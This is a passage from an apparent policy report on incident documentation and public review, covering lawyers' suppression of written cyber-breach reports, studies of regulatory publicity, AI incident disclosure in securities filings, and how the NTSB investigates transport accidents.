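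In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of a lawsuit. A related rule protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect litigation. Both can cover a forensic investigator whom a lawyer hires to help give legal advice, so companies often put a lawyer in charge of the whole response. But these protections don't cover ordinary business, so the more an investigation looks like an attempt to improve security, the less likely a court is to protect it.

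The lawyers' main precaution was to avoid putting findings in writing. All 23 said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. A 2020 ruling on a data breach at the bank Capital One had made them less confident that they could keep reports from plaintiffs. One lawyer said about three-quarters of his cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and at most a quarter did now. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

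The worst failures were the least likely to be documented. Several lawyers said they would probably not request a report if the client's security had been very poor, if it had responded negligently or if a lawsuit was likely. They were more willing when the attackers had got past good defences. One lawyer commissioned a full report only if the breach had affected nobody, because then there was no risk that anyone would see the report. A public review body that relied on companies' own reports would therefore have better documentation of minor failures than of serious ones.

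When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator lists nine repairs and the client makes three, a plaintiff can cite the other six after the next breach. A list of general improvements can also suggest to a court that the investigator was doing ordinary security work, which weakens the claim to privilege.

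Lawyers also controlled who heard the findings. Most restricted strategic discussions to a small group of senior decision makers. Technical staff might join a call to supply the facts investigators needed, then have to leave. Some lawyers insisted on being copied on every email. Several preferred to hire a security firm that had never worked for the client, because a court was more likely to see its work as legal assistance. The new firm then had to learn the client's network during the attack.

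Insurers almost never received anything in writing from the investigators. An insurance broker described lawyers who presented slides but would not let insurers keep copies or photograph them. How much regulators learned depended on their power over the company. One lawyer always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission because clients needed a good relationship with it, but many thought requests from the Federal Trade Commission were not worth complying with. A state insurance regulator who could threaten to revoke a company's licence usually got the information. Another regulator had mostly stopped asking for reports because companies so rarely had one.

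### How much harm the secrecy does

Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, and they had some good arguments for caution. Early theories about an attack are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive blamed the IT director's hacked computer until timestamps showed the attackers had got in earlier. Some lawyers also complained that security firms pad their reports with stock recommendations to sell more services.

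The investigators' objections were more practical. One said he could not read aloud 7,000 internet addresses that a client needed to block. When staff leave, their successors have no report to consult. IT managers who want money for a repair cannot show their superiors an outside expert's written recommendation. Investigators said that lawyers often made mistakes when passing on technical advice, and some lawyers also doubted that a spoken briefing was enough. The investigators earn money from writing reports, but their examples are specific enough to take seriously.

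These accounts only partly fit the incentive models. Pfaff and Sanchirico predicted that firms would avoid audits that could produce evidence against them. But most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought this danger was more theoretical than real for security tests before a breach, because the benefits of testing were so large. Lawyers did tone down the results, and one told a security firm to leave an alarming assessment as a draft. After a breach, companies still investigated because they had to get the attackers out. In these interviews, fear of lawsuits affected whether companies wrote down what they found much more than whether they looked for problems. The models combine these two choices, and it may help to separate them.

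The lawyers' caution also seems out of proportion to the risk. Schwarcz and colleagues cite studies showing that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and that few lawsuits reach the exchange of evidence. They suggest that law firms specialising in breaches have a commercial reason to stress privilege, because it keeps lawyers in charge. If so, a company may act as though a review were far riskier than it is, and a modest legal protection may not reassure it.

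Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would cover a company's response to any breach, whether or not a lawyer took part. The company could share its findings with insurers or regulators without losing the privilege. In return, companies would have to disclose more about serious incidents. One version would require them to preserve server logs and disk copies through a separate process, so that plaintiffs could examine the evidence without seeing the company's own analysis. This separation of evidence from analysis resembles statement protection. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that the privilege could make companies less accountable if it came without the new duties.

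A 2013 data breach at the retailer Target suggests how companies might respond to a compulsory inquiry. Payment card rules required a certified outsider to investigate and share the results with the card industry's standards body. Target accepted that plaintiffs could obtain this report, but its lawyers oversaw a second investigation and persuaded a court to keep that one private. None of the lawyers interviewed recommended running two investigations to protect privilege, mainly because of the cost.

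Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews like these cannot establish how common each practice is or what causes it. They recruited many participants through insurers' lists of approved firms and did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. They took notes instead of recording, because early conversations showed that recording would make people uncomfortable or cause them to withdraw. They later sent all participants a summary to check, which led to only minor changes. Lawyers who admitted to discouraging written reports are unlikely to have exaggerated their secrecy, but they had little reason to describe anything that might break the law. These lawyers were mostly worried about private lawsuits. A company that expected a public body to investigate and publish anyway would gain less from having no report of its own, and might prefer to have its version in writing.

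## Statistical studies of firms after accidents and publicity

Interviews show how firms guard what they write down, but not whether they become safer once the public hears about a failure. Comparing firms makes this hard to determine, because those that get bad publicity are usually more dangerous to begin with. Two studies of American workplaces avoided this problem. One used a penalty cut-off that determined which violations the regulator publicised, and the other used a law that required only some mine owners to publish their safety records.

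### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. Only about 1 per cent of inspections led to penalties that large. The press releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) measured how publicity about one workplace affected other workplaces nearby.

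Johnson used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A factory fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but it is much more likely to get a press release. Johnson looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. If those workplaces have markedly fewer violations when the first factory's fine was just above the cut-off than when it was just below, publicity is the likely reason, because nothing else should change at the cut-off.

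Johnson found a drop of 0.40 violations per inspection. But the regional offices followed the rule loosely, and passing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. He therefore divided 0.40 by 0.24 to estimate the effect of an actual press release, and got about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. Workplaces near a factory fined just below the cut-off averaged 2.3, so this is a 73 per cent fall. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could be as small as a fifth. The effect was about half as large when Johnson included workplaces up to 10 kilometres away, and somewhat smaller again at 50 kilometres.

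In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) found that the drop disappeared when he replaced the real cut-off with invented ones. Before 2009, only two regions had used a $40,000 cut-off, and violations dropped at that amount only in those two regions. Workplaces near a factory fined just above the cut-off also had 47 per cent fewer inspections following a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers. This result is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that firms were making work safer as well as preparing better for inspectors.

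The published paper estimates that one press release reduces violations as much as 210 extra inspections. The earlier draft put the figure at 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 kilometres that OSHA later inspected. The exact number therefore deserves less weight than the evidence that press releases reduced violations.

The evidence that the publicised workplaces themselves improved is weaker. Workplaces fined just above the cut-off had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than those fined just below it. But when Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the gap shrank to 0.64 and could easily have been due to chance.

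OSHA's cut-off works like a severity threshold, except that the agency did not announce it. Employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below the line, and Johnson found no sign of penalties bunching there. OSHA's inspectors also collected the evidence. The press releases therefore worked when firms had little chance to avoid them. A company that knows the threshold and holds the evidence itself may behave differently.

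### Safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list deaths and severe safety citations at their mines in their financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must also file a notice within four business days. The mine safety regulator already published its inspection results online, usually within a day, so the rule gave investors almost no new facts.

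*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) uses data from 2002 to 2013 to compare how about 2,700 mines covered by the rule and about 23,500 others changed after it began. Better equipment or stricter inspectors should affect both groups, so any extra change at the covered mines is probably due to the rule. At the covered mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the other mines. However, covered coal mines also produced less per hour of work, which raised their labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. The published version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), also reports falls in citations, injuries and productivity.

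Christensen and colleagues found no evidence that minor citations increased at the covered mines. They should have increased if inspectors had become more lenient, recording severe violations as minor ones because they knew investors would see a severe citation.

Under-reporting is harder to rule out for injuries, because mine operators report safety information to the regulator themselves. But the new rule did not require financial reports to list non-fatal injuries, so it gave operators little extra reason to hide them. The fall in productivity also suggests a real change, since miners who follow safety procedures more carefully may well work more slowly, whereas a company can under-report injuries without producing less coal.

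### Knowledge or pressure

Both studies found changes in practice that made harm less likely. Firms might have made those changes because they learned something about a hazard, or because they already knew about it and started to worry about publicity. The distinction matters for a public review because, if worry about publicity explains all of the changes, a regulator could publish a list of offenders and save the cost of an investigation.

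Johnson tested whether firms used the press releases as a guide to what OSHA cared about. If they did, they should have fixed mainly the kinds of violation described there. Violations of the standards that the publicised factory had broken fell by 0.22 per inspection, but so did violations of all other standards. In the draft, he took a similar result as evidence against this kind of learning. The result is less clear-cut in percentage terms. The first group was smaller to begin with, so it fell by about 25 per cent and the other by about 15 per cent, though both estimates are too rough to show that the difference is real. Firms may have learned a little from the details, but they also fixed many violations the press release did not mention.

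The evidence for pressure is stronger. Johnson found that a press release reduced violations at workplaces within 10 kilometres by about 1.8 per inspection in areas where unions were relatively common, but had practically no effect where they were less common. Managers in both kinds of area could learn the same facts from the same article. He concludes that employers acted when their workers were strong enough to make demands. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, OSHA's former director said company lawyers had told him that their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine.

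The mine owners already had their own inspection results, so they can't have learned much about their mines from the new rule. But when companies filed notices of imminent danger under the rule, their share prices fell by an average of 0.41 per cent. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment.

Neither the press releases nor the financial reports included an investigation of why the failures had happened. The studies are therefore good evidence for publishing failures, but they cannot show what an investigation adds. Pressure may be enough if a hazard is well understood, like a missing guardrail. But firms also need an explanation when nobody yet knows how to prevent the failure.

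### Learning from accidents

Research on organisational learning is closer to this question because it studies what happens after accidents rather than after publicity. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) found that American coal mines learned from disasters at other mines as well as from their own. The second result supports publication, since mine operators can learn from another company's disaster only if they hear about it.

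The kind of accident also seems to matter. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) found that American airlines whose earlier accidents had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents than those whose earlier accidents had similar causes. This was mainly true of specialised airlines. One explanation is that people settle for a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot, after a run of similar accidents, but investigate more deeply when the causes vary.

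In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses with no clear warning of danger. This fits the experiments in which people treated near misses as successes, and suggests professional safety departments make the same mistake.

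Studies of this kind can easily overestimate learning. Suppose 100 equally safe airlines each have a 10 per cent chance of an accident in any year. About ten will have one this year, but only about one of those ten will have another next year. Accidents in that group will have fallen by about 90 per cent even if nobody learned anything. Researchers often compare each company with its own long-run average, but this does not completely solve the problem, because a company with more accidents than its average early in the period must fall below that average later.

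The airline results also cannot separate the effect of the accident from the effect of the review, because federal investigators examine every civil aircraft accident in the United States, which leaves no unreviewed accidents for comparison. An airline may improve after an accident because investigators explained what went wrong, because its pilots were frightened, or because insurers demanded changes. The improvement is therefore consistent with the claim that public reviews work but does not test it.

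### Voluntary and compelled recalls

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, compared recalls that carmakers started themselves with recalls that were forced on them. They found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls, measuring learning by whether a carmaker had fewer recalls later. Perhaps managers who choose to admit a fault also want to know its cause, while those under orders do the minimum.

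This could be consistent with the mine study, although safety there improved after Congress forced companies to disclose their citations. Congress did not tell the owners how to get fewer citations, so they still had to decide what to change. The workplaces near a publicised factory were under no new orders at all. Compulsory publicity may give managers a reason to act, and they may also learn more when they choose the remedy themselves.

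Research on news coverage gives this explanation some support. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that coverage affected voluntary recalls but not involuntary ones, and only when the fault was severe. So publicity appears to influence decisions that managers are free to make.

Existing differences between carmakers may also explain the recall finding. A regulator has to force a recall only when a carmaker has failed to act. Suppose one carmaker has an excellent testing laboratory and another has a poor one. The first finds most of its own faults and recalls the cars voluntarily, while the second waits for the regulator. The first will probably have fewer recalls in later years because of its laboratory, not because its earlier recalls were voluntary. If the regulator stopped forcing recalls, the second carmaker might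 leave its faulty cars on the road.

Later recalls are also an uncertain measure of learning because, like any count of reports, they depend partly on what a company admits. In a review of research on recalls, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) suggest that outside pressure could lead managers to start more voluntary recalls or to suppress them for fear of looking incompetent. Johnson's count of deaths and hospitalisations is less open to this problem.

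Together, these studies give more support to compulsory publication than to compulsory remedies, but only for failures a regulator can find out about. None of them includes data on what happened to faults that a company found and kept secret.

### AI incidents in securities filings

Publicly traded AI companies must also tell investors about their risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 annual filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024, though many mentions were generic. No SEC rule lists the AI failures that a company must report, as the mine safety rule does for citations. The company must decide whether a failure is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

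Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often particular failures appear in these filings. They matched 21 US-listed companies to 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports. For each incident, they searched the annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events that the company filed over the following 12 months.

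| The most specific thing the company disclosed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general risk of the same type | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even among the 278 general warnings, only 84 covered both the technology involved and the kind of harm it caused. The other 194 covered just one.

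The count of seven specific disclosures looks fairly reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found nothing they had missed. The split between the top two rows is less certain, because a second coder disagreed about all three legal cases. When Chincholikar and Chawla reviewed those cases, they moved one to the top row, which raised that row's count from four incidents to five.

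### Materiality or evasion

The simplest explanation for the gap is that most of the incidents did not matter to investors. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307, and a bad answer from a chatbot rarely affects the value of companies that large. Most of the incidents that appeared in the filings had led to big losses or legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car subsidiary. Companies specifically disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

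A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It used language models to code 1,901 AI incidents and the risks that the companies involved had disclosed before and after each incident. The study checked only whether a company had mentioned the right type of risk, which is a much easier test to pass. Companies still failed it for half the incidents. They had disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as false output or security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media.

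The contrast also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned of the relevant risk before 66 per cent of its system failures but before none of its harms to society. General secrecy about AI would not explain this difference. The pattern is roughly what one would expect if companies report what threatens their profits, because system failures can cost a company money directly, whereas harm spread across the whole public rarely gives any one person grounds to sue.

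A company may gain by leaving an incident out of its financial filings even when newspapers have already covered it. In the mine study, investors reacted more strongly to safety problems when companies repeated them in these filings, even though anyone could already look them up.

Some of the filings are also hard to explain by materiality alone. Scams and other frauds ought to threaten a company's reputation, yet companies never disclosed the relevant risk for 42 per cent of these incidents. Amazon had warned of the right type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. A company that large may reasonably consider a single incident too small to mention, but an outsider cannot check this without knowing what the incident cost. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only disclosures, so they cannot tell a harmless omission from a harmful one.

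The wording of the filings raises a similar doubt. In 845 cases, a company warned of a risk both before and after the incident. In 45 per cent of these it left the passage unchanged, and in another 44 per cent it made changes that added nothing about the risk. An investor who reads that a system "could" fail may not realise that it already has. Lawyers may choose such wording to avoid admitting anything, which would be defensive disclosure, but the text would look the same if they had judged the incident too minor to mention.

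Chincholikar and Chawla tested whether companies are more open about more serious incidents. They found specific disclosures for 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones. With so few cases, their test had less than a one in four chance of detecting even a threefold difference. A weak relationship between severity and disclosure would not prove evasion, because severity for the victims is not the same as cost to the company.

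Materiality is the better explanation for most of the gap, though evasion may account for some of it. Even if every company followed the rules honestly, a review body could not rely on these filings, because disclosure depends on how much a failure matters to shareholders rather than how badly it hurt anyone else. The mine safety rule avoided this problem by having no materiality test, so owners must list every severe citation, however little it affects the share price.

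*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require a company to compensate or otherwise help many customers. Such a list would leave companies less room for judgement, but it would still mainly cover harm to the business and its customers, and it would miss AI developers that do not file with the SEC. Allmendinger and colleagues had to exclude OpenAI from their comparison for that reason, although they linked it to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

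## Transport accident boards

American aviation rules give an airline far less discretion than securities rules, which let a company decide whether a failure matters enough to mention. If turbulence breaks a passenger's leg, the event counts as an accident, and the airline must notify the NTSB immediately, even if the injury costs it nothing.

### What counts as an accident

The US regulation *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR) sets the threshold. It defines an aircraft accident as an event between the first person boarding and the last one leaving in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. A death counts if it occurs within 30 days. An injury is serious if, for example, it requires more than 48 hours in hospital or involves any broken bone other than a simple fracture of the fingers, toes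 or nose. Damage is substantial if it weakens the aircraft or impairs its flight, and would normally need major repair. Dented skin, damaged tyres and the failure of a single engine do not count.

The regulation also covers serious incidents, but it lists them instead of defining them. The list includes an in-flight fire, a failure of the flight controls, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays and an airliner landing on a taxiway. The operator must report these events immediately too, but the NTSB does not have to investigate them. The operator files a written report only if the board asks for one.

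Other countries rely more on judgement. The Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Definition of aviation accident serious incident and incident* describes a serious incident as one with "a high probability of an accident". That wording can cover events that nobody thought to list. But someone has to estimate the probability, and the near-miss experiments suggest people do this badly after a lucky escape.

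The trigger for railway investigations narrowed in 2024. Before then, the NTSB had to investigate every railway accident that involved a death, substantial property damage or a passenger train. Congress then exempted most accidents involving trespassers or road crossings unless the board selects them, as *Title 49—Transportation* now shows. These accidents seldom reveal an unknown hazard, so the board will probably learn almost as much without investigating them all. The board has always chosen which highway crashes to investigate, and it has chosen some that involved automated vehicles.

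### How a threshold goes out of date

In 2010 the NTSB decided that damage to a drone would count as an accident only if the drone weighed at least 300 pounds or someone had died or been seriously injured. Without the weight limit, the board would have had to investigate numerous small crashes that offered no safety lessons. But by 2022, companies were using lighter drones for deliveries over populated areas and beyond the operator's sight. The NTSB's *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2022) replaced the weight limit with a test of whether the drone holds an FAA airworthiness certificate.

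The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, objected that counting damage to the drone itself would discourage makers from designing drones that crumple on impact to protect whatever they hit. It wanted the rule to count damage of more than $500 to other property. The NTSB replied that the cost of such damage is an arbitrary result of the particular crash and may have nothing to do with safety. Other critics wanted to exempt experimental drones, which often fly over remote test ranges. The board refused because some of these aircraft may later carry passengers, and a test crash can reveal a fault before then.

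The certificate test adjusts as the FAA changes its view of which drones need certification, so the NTSB does not have to keep rewriting it. But if the FAA wrongly treats a dangerous type of drone as harmless, a crash that damages only the drone will not trigger an investigation.

### From the first call to the public docket

After an accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage and all flight, maintenance and voice recordings until the NTSB takes them over. The operator may move wreckage only to rescue people, prevent further damage or protect the public. It must also keep any internal documents and memos about the accident. This rule would stop a company from destroying an awkward memo, but the company could still follow the cyberattack lawyers' example and avoid writing one.

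In 2022 the NTSB could impose a penalty of at most $1,850 per violation for failing to notify it. Such a small penalty is enough only because an airliner crash is impossible to hide.

Investigators set up a command post near the site and form groups to study different parts of the accident. Under the *party system*, they also choose firms involved in the accident and other organisations, such as government agencies, to supply experts to the investigation. The NTSB's *The Party System* presents this as a way for an agency with about 400 employees to handle its workload. Only the FAA has a right to take part. The board picks the others for their technical knowledge and, where practical, excludes people who had a direct role in the accident.

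Lawyers and people who represent insurers or claimants cannot serve as party representatives. NTSB guidance (2024) also excludes lawyers, journalists and the parties' press officers from the investigators' nightly progress meeting. The agreement that parties sign forbids them to withhold relevant information, and the NTSB can expel a party that does. Parties may not release findings to the public on their own, but they may share them with colleagues who need them to fix a hazard. A manufacturer can therefore start on a repair long before the final report.

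Each group writes a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy before it goes into a public file called the docket. The board may then hold a hearing, where investigators, board members and the parties question witnesses under oath. The parties can then propose findings, which also go into the docket, but NTSB staff analyse the evidence and write the final report without them. Board members vote on the report at a public meeting, although the NTSB's *The Investigative Process* notes that an office director can approve some reports instead.

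The inquiry into UPS Flight 2976 has followed this process. The cargo plane crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, killing 15 people, and the NTSB held a two-day hearing in May 2026. At the end of the hearing, the NTSB's chair said she hoped to have the final report by May 2027.

### The duty to reply

The final report names one or more probable causes, but its recommendations are usually the most important part. The board cannot enforce them, but *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department. The response must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and include a timetable for any adoption and reasons for any refusal. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens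 the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply. The Secretary of Transportation must also report to Congress each year on unfinished and rejected recommendations about airlines, and explain any missed deadline. The FAA can still refuse a recommendation, but it must defend its refusal in public. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks all recipients to reply on the same timetable, but the law requires a reply from the Secretary, not from airlines or manufacturers.

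### What a court can use

The law keeps much less of an accident investigation out of court than people often assume. Under *Title 49—Transportation*, no part of an NTSB report may serve as evidence in a civil action for damages over a matter in that report. But the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* limits this to the report that contains the board's own conclusions. Investigators also write factual reports, and the statute doesn't stop plaintiffs from using those.

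| Material | Can a plaintiff use it in a claim for damages? |
|---|---|
| The board's report, including the probable cause | No |
| Investigators' factual reports | Yes |
| Cockpit recordings | Only if a judge listens privately and decides that a fair trial requires it |
| Unpublished parts of the cockpit transcript | Only on the same condition, and if the recording is unavailable |

If a judge admits a cockpit recording or an unpublished transcript, it must stay under seal. The ban on using the NTSB's report covers only claims for damages, not criminal trials or FAA enforcement. The FAA takes part in the investigation and can collect evidence for an enforcement case at the same time. Witness interviews may also go into the public docket, although anyone can object and the board can withhold them. An engineer who speaks to the NTSB therefore cannot assume the conversation will stay private.

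American law thus protects the board's opinion about the cause better than it protects what most witnesses say. The opinion is kept out of court, so a company does not lose a lawsuit simply because the board blamed it, and the board does not have to write with a jury in mind. This rule does less to encourage witnesses to be candid. Candor matters less for the cockpit recording, since pilots cannot choose what it captures.

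A company that is party to an investigation must give the board the findings of its internal review, including passages covered by attorney-client privilege. The company can mark those passages, but the board decides whether to publish them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to keep its review short.

### The closure of the dockets in 2026

The protection for cockpit recordings dates from the 1988 crash of Delta Flight 1141. Shortly before takeoff, the crew joked about the flight attendants' dating habits and about the recorder preserving the joke if they crashed. The plane then crashed because they had set the wing flaps incorrectly. The release of the recording humiliated the pilots and the airline, and Congress banned the board from releasing such audio, though it can still publish a written transcript.

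In May 2026 the board discovered that it had accidentally released some audio. Investigators of the UPS crash had heard an unexplained ringing on the cockpit recording, made spectrograms (pictures of the frequencies in a sound), and put them in the docket. According to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, the engineer and YouTuber Scott Manley remarked online that someone could probably turn them back into sound. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and said he knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes with AI. He kept the result to himself, but other people posted theirs.

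The board responded by closing public access to the dockets of all its investigations. It soon restored access to most of them, but 41 were still under review when the story appeared. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called posts that used the reconstructed audio "disgusting" and asked social media companies to remove them.

The spectrograms were useful in the docket because they showed outsiders how investigators had studied the ringing. But the board can no longer assume that a technical image reveals less than the recording it was made from. It will probably have to withhold some evidence it used to publish, which will make its work harder for outsiders to check. Manley, a pilot, thought the UPS crew seemed more professional in the reconstructed audio than in the transcript because they sounded so calm.

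### The international rules

Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for the investigation. The NTSB sends a representative if an American company operated, designed or built the aircraft, or if it was registered in the United States. The investigating country therefore cannot exclude the maker's home government, whose help is useful if that country has few experts of its own. This arrangement also extends the party system's conflict of interest to international investigations, because the maker's engineers often serve as the representative's advisers.

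Like American law, Annex 13 makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and separates it from proceedings about blame. Unlike American law, it restricts witness statements, as well as cockpit recordings, to use in the investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. This protects witnesses more than the American docket does, but the protection depends on a judgement that nobody can predict when the witness is speaking. Annex 13 also calls for a final report within 12 months if possible, and for a public update on each anniversary of the accident if not.

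### TWA Flight 800 and the party system

In July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Boeing became a party to the investigation and assigned engineers from its commercial division to work full-time with the National Transportation Safety Board. Investigators soon suspected the centre wing fuel tank, which sits above equipment that gives off heat. The board asked Boeing for any information about heating problems in that tank. Boeing replied that it had no test data, and its officials said the temperature inside could not rise above a certain level.

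Boeing's military division had studied the problem in 1980 for the Air Force, whose version of the 747 had overheating tanks. GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter from Congress's audit office, describes how the study reached the NTSB. A librarian at a Boeing site in Oklahoma found it during a clear-out in December 1997. The military division decided that it belonged to the Air Force and handed it over. The NTSB and Boeing's commercial division first heard of it at an Air Force meeting in March 1999. The board asked for the full study but received only a summary. It got the rest in June, after a Senate subcommittee intervened.

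The evidence does not establish that Boeing deliberately withheld the study. Boeing's commercial officials admitted that they should have found it in 1996 and blamed an incomplete search. Officials in both divisions said that, to their knowledge, nobody had held it back deliberately. GAO recorded these denials without ruling on them. Boeing (1999) went further in a press release, saying that congressional investigators had cleared it of intentional withholding and quoting Senator Chuck Grassley, who had requested the inquiry, as saying they had found "no evidence of a conspiracy". Boeing also described the document as a study of fuel pump performance, though its title was *Center Wing Fuel Tank Heating Study*.

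Even if every denial is true, the case exposes a weakness in the party system, because the NTSB relied on Boeing to search its own files. The parties can check each other only if they know enough to object. Salon (1999) reported the argument of the system's defenders that the result is balanced because everyone at the table has a conflict of interest. An airline, for example, has good reason to object if a manufacturer unfairly blames its pilots. But in 1996 no other party could have told the board that Boeing's answer was wrong, because the study was in Boeing's records.

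The NTSB criticised Boeing even though the company took part in the investigation. Tests by the board and by Boeing contradicted the claim about temperature. In December 1996, two and a half years before it saw the study, the board recommended action on heat in the tanks. It eventually concluded that fuel vapour in the tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank, and listed the design and certification of the 747 among the contributing factors.

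The board's chairman and its aviation director told GAO that having the study earlier would still have saved time and resources. They also thought it might have helped in 1990, when the centre fuel tank of a Boeing 737 exploded in Manila. If the board had seen the study then, it might have made its recommendations before Flight 800 took off.

The board's chairman, Jim Hall, had meanwhile asked the research organisation RAND to review how the agency worked. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system "works well under most circumstances", despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or public trust in it. It recommended strengthening the system rather than abolishing it. It also raised concerns about the board's lack of training, equipment and facilities. These shortages are connected to the conflicts of interest, because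 an agency that cannot run its own tests has to rely on what the parties tell it.

The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported concern that companies were lobbying board officials over the scope and wording of findings. Some experts wanted the board to rely more on government laboratories and universities, which have less at stake but know less about a particular aircraft than its manufacturer does.

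Victims have the most reason to challenge a manufacturer, but they cannot take part in an investigation, as Green and Pounian (2016) note in *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review*. The ruling they discuss also prevents victims from asking a court to review the probable cause. Green and Pounian work for a law firm that represents crash victims, so they have an interest too, but the imbalance they describe is real. A manufacturer can work alongside investigators for months and then submit its own theory of the accident, while bereaved families are excluded from the investigation.

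### The board's record

The NTSB's web pages give different counts of the cases it handles each year. One gives about 2,000 in aviation and 500 in other kinds of transport, while another gives 1,200 and 60. The board has about 400 employees, many of whom are not investigators, so this is roughly three to six cases per employee. It can manage this only because most cases are small and other people do some of the work. For instance, it can ask the FAA to gather the facts of an accident, but it must determine the cause itself.

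The board tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, but the hardest cases can take much longer. The report on Flight 800 took four years. A slow report does not always delay repairs, because the board can issue recommendations as soon as it finds a hazard, as it did with fuel tanks during the Flight 800 investigation.

By the board's own count, recipients have adopted roughly four in five of its recommendations over its history. That is impressive for an agency that cannot compel anyone, but the board itself judges whether a response is good enough, and the figure counts an easy checklist change the same as an aircraft redesign. The figure also does not show long delays. The FAA did not require airlines to make fuel tanks less flammable until 2008, nearly 12 years after the board's first recommendations on the subject. Nor does the figure reflect disputes like the one with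 the FAA over the 2025 Washington collision.

Flying has become far safer since accident boards were set up, as their supporters often point out, but the fall in accidents does not show how much the boards contributed. Over the same decades, airlines bought more reliable engines, trained crews in better simulators and installed systems that warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft. The NTSB recommended some of these improvements, but engineers, insurers and regulators had their own reasons to want them.

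Looking at a single hazard removes some of these other causes, but then chance becomes a problem. Suppose a fault destroys one airliner every five years on average, and the board recommends a repair that does not work. There is still about a one in seven chance of no such crash in the next ten years. Tracing the steps from investigation to remedy is more convincing. With the fuel tanks, the board identified a danger that the manufacturer had told it could not arise, tests confirmed the danger, and the regulator eventually required a remedy. This shows that the industry learned something from the investigation, though it cannot establish how many lives were saved.

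### Confidential reports of smaller mistakes

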